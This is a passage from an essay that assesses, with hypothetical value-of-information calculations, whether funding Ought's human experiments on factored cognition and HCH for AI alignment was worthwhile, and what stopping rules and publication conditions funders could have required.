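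Christiano himself gave $900,000 of that $3.8 million, and he and Open Philanthropy together provided 92% of it. Their judgments of the work weren't independent, since Open Philanthropy had relied on his opinion from the start. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* noted that almost all of Ought's money came from two sources. This smaller fund called the approach "interesting and worth trying" and made a small grant, partly to help Ought find a wider group of donors.

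In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology, announced AI safety grants using part of $10 million that Elon Musk had pledged. It recommended $225,000 for a project on factored cognition led by Owain Evans at Oxford, who also worked with Ought. In his summary on the institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* page, Evans proposes using humans "as stand-ins for AI" because nobody could yet test iterated amplification directly. The institute published his reasoning without adding its own assessment.

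### Betting on a rare success

Ought described its donors as "hits-based", a term from a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He compared a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he considered them equally promising.

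His examples included Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, and the Rockefeller Foundation, which supported the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution. He acknowledged that such stories may suffer from survivorship bias, because people remember the gambles that succeeded.

Under this argument, the failures themselves are worth nothing. Suppose a funder backs 20 projects at $1 million each, and each has a 5% chance of producing something worth $40 million. On average one succeeds, and the funder gets back twice what it spent. The return would be the same if the other 19 teams left no record of their work. But the bet depends on a small probability that is hard to estimate. If the chance of success is really 2%, the same $20 million brings back only $16 million on average. In *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving says it suspects that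 its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and it counts failures as "part of the cost".

Some evidence suggests that patient funding produces more major successes. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists wrote more papers that were highly cited, but also more that did worse than anything they had published before. The study supports giving good scientists room to fail, but it doesn't suggest that anyone benefited from the failures.

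Christiano's remark about rejecting the scheme relies on a different argument, that a failure is valuable because it stops people from spending more on a bad idea. For this reason, a project can be worth funding even if it has no chance of a large success. A $100,000 trial that shows a $20 million programme won't work saves many times what it cost.

Funders often treat the two arguments as one. In 2017 Good Ventures summed up the approach it shared with Open Philanthropy as "taking risks and learning from failure". Open Philanthropy also speaks of "giving to learn", but by this it means that a funder sometimes has to make grants in a field to find out what else it could fund.

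The two arguments call for different experiments. Someone hoping for a hit would want a task so hard that success would be impressive, but failure is more informative on a task where a sound idea would probably work. If Shah was right that Ought mostly chose very challenging tasks, then hits-based giving is the better justification for what Ought did, and learning enough to reject the scheme, as Christiano hoped to do, would have required easier tasks.

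Christiano had reasons that didn't depend on either outcome. He thought factored evaluation might help AI systems work on society's long-term problems even if it wasn't critical for alignment. He also thought a modest-sized group should study how to delegate hard, open-ended work, though this wouldn't have been his highest priority without the connection to AI.

### Putting a price on a test

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when someone makes it after learning a result instead of before. A result that can't change the decision has no value by this definition.

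Suppose a funder is considering a $20 million programme to build AI oversight on HCH. The programme pays off only if HCH is feasible, which the funder believes is 30% likely, and success would be worth $80 million. Before deciding, the funder can run one of the two tests from the earlier belief calculation. HCH would fail the very difficult test 90% of the time if it is feasible and 99% of the time if it is not. It would fail the moderate test 40% of the time if it is feasible and 95% of the time if it is not. All of these figures are hypothetical.

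Without a test, the expected gain from the programme in millions of dollars is

0.30 × 80 − 20 = 4

so the funder goes ahead. The programme breaks even when the funder's belief is 20/80, or 25%. A failure is therefore useful only if it lowers the belief from 30% to below 25%.

Failing the very difficult test lowers the probability to 28%, and passing raises it to 81%. The funder goes ahead in both cases, so the test is worth $0 and the funder shouldn't pay for it, even though it produces real evidence.

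Failing the moderate test lowers the belief to about 15%. This is below the line, so the funder stops. Stopping after a failure has two effects:

- If HCH isn't feasible, the funder saves $20 million. The chance that HCH isn't feasible and fails the test is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, so the expected saving is $13.3 million.
- If HCH is feasible, the funder gives up a net gain of $60 million. The chance that HCH is feasible and fails anyway is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, so the expected loss is $7.2 million.

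The moderate test is worth the difference, about $6.1 million, before subtracting what it costs to run.

Now suppose success would be worth only $60 million. The programme would then lose $2 million on average, so the funder would stop by default. It would go ahead only if it put the chance of success at 33% or more. A failed test would confirm the decision to stop, so only a successful one could change it.

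| | Success worth $80M | Success worth $60M |
|---|---|---|
| Decision without a test | Go ahead | Stop |
| Result that can change it | Failure | Success |
| Value of the very difficult test | $0 | $1.1M |
| Value of the moderate test | $6.1M | $6.5M |

The $1.1 million is hits-based giving on a small scale. HCH passes the very difficult test less than 4% of the time, but a pass makes the programme worth about $29 million on average.

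A failure is worth funding only for someone who would otherwise have continued with the approach. Christiano was in that position in 2019. He called factored evaluation a major component of his best guess about how to address alignment, and he thought AI systems might literally replace the humans in Ought's experiments. A company with no plans to use HCH would have changed what it did only if the experiments had succeeded.

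### Whether a sound idea would have passed

How much a failure is worth depends heavily on how often a sound idea would fail the same test. Call this probability *m*. If success is worth $80 million and the other invented figures stay as they are, stopping after a failure gains

13.3 − 18*m*

million dollars on average. This reaches zero when *m* is about 0.74. If a feasible HCH would fail the test more than three times in four, the funder should ignore the failure and carry on.

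Relay was probably well past that point, since inexperienced strangers would struggle with it even if HCH could work. A more basic problem with Ought's SAT sessions and album-review games was that Ought hadn't said in advance what result would count against factored cognition.

We can apply the formula to the movie-review experiment without inventing error rates. The experiment would have shown no clear gain 82% of the time if the second layer of argument raised accuracy by ten percentage points, and 97.5% of the time if it made no difference. Even if we generously assume that the whole $20 million programme depended on that gain, the unclear result would lower a 30% belief in the gain only to about 26.5%, still just above the funding threshold. On these assumptions, the same finding could have been worth millions with several hundred reviews instead of 49.

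OpenAI's physics debates did much better because the team was looking for a dishonest strategy that reliably won. Sound rules wouldn't allow one, so the team was unlikely to find obfuscated arguments unless the rules were flawed.

The larger experiment, with trees of ten and 100 half-hour turns, would also have met this condition. The 5,500 hours of work in its trees would cost $137,500 at Ought's wage, and a control group with the same number of turns would double that. Given the odds suggested earlier for its worst result, stopping after that result would be worth about $9 million to the funder in the example. The full cost would be several times the wages, since participants would need months of practice and somebody would have to build the software. But if these numbers were roughly right, even a year of Ought's budget would be small compared with $9 million.

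### Whether anyone would have stopped

A funder who would carry on regardless of the result gets no value from a test. If there is only a 20% chance that the funder in the example would act on a failure of the moderate test, the test's value falls from $6.1 million to $1.2 million.

Ought changed course several times. It dropped relay, moved from producing answers to judging them, and eventually stopped the human experiments. Open Philanthropy had predicted this flexibility and made it easier by giving general support, which Ought could redirect without asking permission.

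The funders' own decisions are harder to connect to the results. Open Philanthropy planned a yearly phone call and a review of whatever Ought had published. It listed questions about progress on hiring, research and testing, and about any significant changes of plan. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant, expected to lean strongly towards renewal if the research looked "impressive" to Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers. The grant page doesn't name any result that would lead Open Philanthropy to stop funding Ought.

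In January 2020, when the relay results had been public for a year, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting Ought "similarly" to before. That may have been the right response, given how weak the evidence was. If so, the results were not worth much to Open Philanthropy.

### Whether people heard about it

Researchers often don't publish null results, which show no clear effect. In 2014 the political scientists Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed up more than 200 social-science experiments run through the same American survey programme. They knew about every experiment from the start, so they could count the unpublished ones too. Researchers were about 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones. Most of the unpublished null results were never sent to a journal, because the researchers had lost interest or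 assumed that no one would publish them.

Publishing only successes distorts the evidence. Suppose 20 groups try an unsound method on the moderate test, which it passes by luck 5% of the time. There is a 64% chance that at least one group gets a pass. If only groups that get a pass publish, a reader who sees one report and doesn't know about the other attempts would raise their confidence in the method from 30% to 84%.

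Ought did better than this, although its full account of relay came late and it gave no success rate for the album-review games. For the movie reviews, Ought released every claim and judgment, with the judges' written explanations, so other researchers could look for causes Ought had missed.

Publishing a failure can also make it more valuable. If three funders are each about to start the $20 million programme, a failure of the moderate test saves three times as much when all of them read the report as when only one does. Writing the report costs a small fraction of that. But it saves money only if the people making the decision read it, and newcomers to alignment often didn't read such reports.

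### Whether ordinary firms had already given the answer

If Wentworth was right about companies, funders paid for an answer that anyone could have had for free. He thought evidence from companies was far cheaper than any experiment, and that researchers who ignore it will progress orders of magnitude more slowly. If that evidence lowers a funder's belief below 25%, the funder has already stopped funding the work, and a failed experiment adds nothing.

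A reader had asked Christiano a similar question in 2019. Designing institutions that get experts to reveal what they know is an old problem, so surely science had already studied it? Christiano replied that economists usually assume that someone can eventually find out the truth or see how things turned out, perhaps partially or at some cost. He thought real institutions almost always depend on at least one of the following:

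- experts whom people already trust, or a person in charge who knows the field
- a trusted person who can follow the experts' reasoning when they explain it
- results that show over time what works.

Christiano didn't know of any institution that did well without all three, and he expected powerful AI to create that situation. A company that builds a bad engine finds out when customers return it, but the judge in a factored-evaluation experiment gets no such feedback. On this view, companies are a poor guide to whether factored evaluation can work.

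His reply explains why the evidence from firms didn't settle the question, but it also supports Wentworth's position a little. People have had good reasons to build institutions that work without trusted experts or visible results, so if nobody has managed it, one explanation is that it can't be done.

A test's value also depends on the funder's initial estimate of HCH's chances. Someone who gives HCH a 2% chance would raise that to only about 20% if it passed the moderate test. That is below the 25% needed to fund the programme, so no result could change their decision and the test is worth nothing to them. It is worth $6.1 million to the funder who starts at 30%. Wentworth and Christiano could therefore have agreed on what each possible result would show and still disagreed about whether to pay for the experiment.

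Wentworth was glad that someone funded the test. He wrote that, sarcasm aside, testing the idea was "a great thing to do". He had decided in 2019 that HCH was a bad idea that experiments would correct, and he called such ideas "the best kind of bad ideas". He mostly waited for this to happen, and thought it had worked for Christiano. An experiment he didn't need could still be useful if it changed the minds of people his argument about companies hadn't convinced.

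Waiting for better language models might have been another cheap way to get evidence, since GPT-3 arrived within a year of Christiano's appeal and soon made some of these experiments far less expensive. But Christiano wanted answers before the models were capable, and testing a model wouldn't show whether people can judge an argument one step at a time.

### Lessons that excuse any failure

Relay gave Goldhaber ideas about software and changed how one player kept notes. Almost every failed project teaches somebody something, so if lessons like these were enough to justify an experiment, almost any experiment would be worth funding.

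A stricter standard is whether the lesson changed anyone's decisions, and whether people could have learned it with less work. Goldhaber's idea that players should be able to hide most of a document is sensible, but someone might have reached it by watching people use the software for a few days. The lesson about obfuscated arguments easily meets this standard. Barnes and Christiano could explain the problem to people who had never seen a debate, and theorists spent years designing new protocols to address it.

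Praise for flexibility can become another excuse. A funder who backs a team because it will adjust its plans will be pleased either way, taking a success as proof of a good idea and a failure followed by a change of plan as proof of a good team. Ought's changes of direction may well have been wise, but they don't show that the earlier experiments were worth their cost.

The best protection against overinterpreting a failure is to write down beforehand what each result would mean. Researchers who predicted that even a sound idea would fail 90% of the time will find it much harder to claim afterwards that a failure was informative.

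### Other uses for the money

A test can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor use of money. If a $1 million test is worth $6.1 million, but another project would produce $10 million of benefit for the same money, the funder should choose the other project. Coefficient Giving uses a "bar" for this, a minimum expected return that every grant has to meet.

Christiano thought that nothing else in AI safety offered a better return on extra money in 2019. The *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* gives a reason to doubt this. The fund made a small grant because it believed Ought lacked suitable people more than money, so extra funding may not have bought much more research at that point.

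It also means that the main thing given up for the experiments was the other work Ought's staff could have done. Christiano guessed that an hour from a very competent contractor did as much good as a donation of $25 to $50, on top of the wage, and he thought Ought's opening for a senior web developer was probably the best chance for someone with those skills to help with alignment. It is very hard to judge, even now, whether those people would have done more good elsewhere, so this objection may be right, but it applies equally to experiments that succeed.

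### What a funder could require beforehand

A funder can't reasonably demand all of this from the first day. When relay began, nobody knew how to play it well, and ending the project after a bad month would have penalized people for still learning the game. Exploratory work needs a small, fixed budget and an end date. The funder can impose stricter conditions when the researchers ask for money to run the main test.

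At that point, supporters and critics should each record how likely they think the experiment is to fail if the idea is sound, and how likely if it is unsound. Coefficient Giving says that its staff already forecast the odds of success and track how those forecasts turn out. That is good practice, but tests with the same odds of success can differ in how much a failure would teach, and measuring that takes both forecasts. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being sound. If a test always gives the right answer, the idea has a 10% chance of passing, and a failure shows that it is unsound. If the test passes ideas one time in ten regardless of whether they are sound, the chance of passing is also 10%, but a failure gives no evidence about the idea.

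The grant agreement could then name the results that would end the programme and the date when someone will check for them. That person shouldn't be a donor or a board member. Christiano was both, and also advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had recognised this kind of problem in his essay. He didn't want to stop friends and allies from giving advice, because he thought they would often have the best ideas, but he wanted staff to disclose such connections and seek opinions from colleagues without them.

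A stopping rule will sometimes end work on a good idea. Even if HCH is feasible, it would fail the moderate test 40% of the time, so the funder could allow a second attempt after a failure and stop only if both fail. If the two attempts were independent, this would raise the value of testing from $6.1 million to about $9.8 million, before subtracting the cost of the extra test. They wouldn't be fully independent if the same team ran both with the same software, which is a good reason to have a different team make the second attempt.

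To make sure the result is published, a funder could set aside money for the write-up and hold back the last payment until the report and data are public. Some journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone has collected data. In 2021 the psychologists Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 such studies with 152 ordinary ones. The ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis 96% of the time, compared with 44% for the studies accepted in advance. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses when publication is certain, but a difference this large suggests that many negative results otherwise go unreported.

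These conditions conflict with another of Karnofsky's principles, supporting strong leaders with few or no strings attached. Conditions could have done harm at Ought, where general support let the staff move to forecasting and then to research papers when they thought they should. A funder could preserve most of that freedom by applying the stopping rule to one line of research instead of the whole organisation. Under that rule, Ought could have spent the rest of the grant after a failure on anything except another round of the same experiment.
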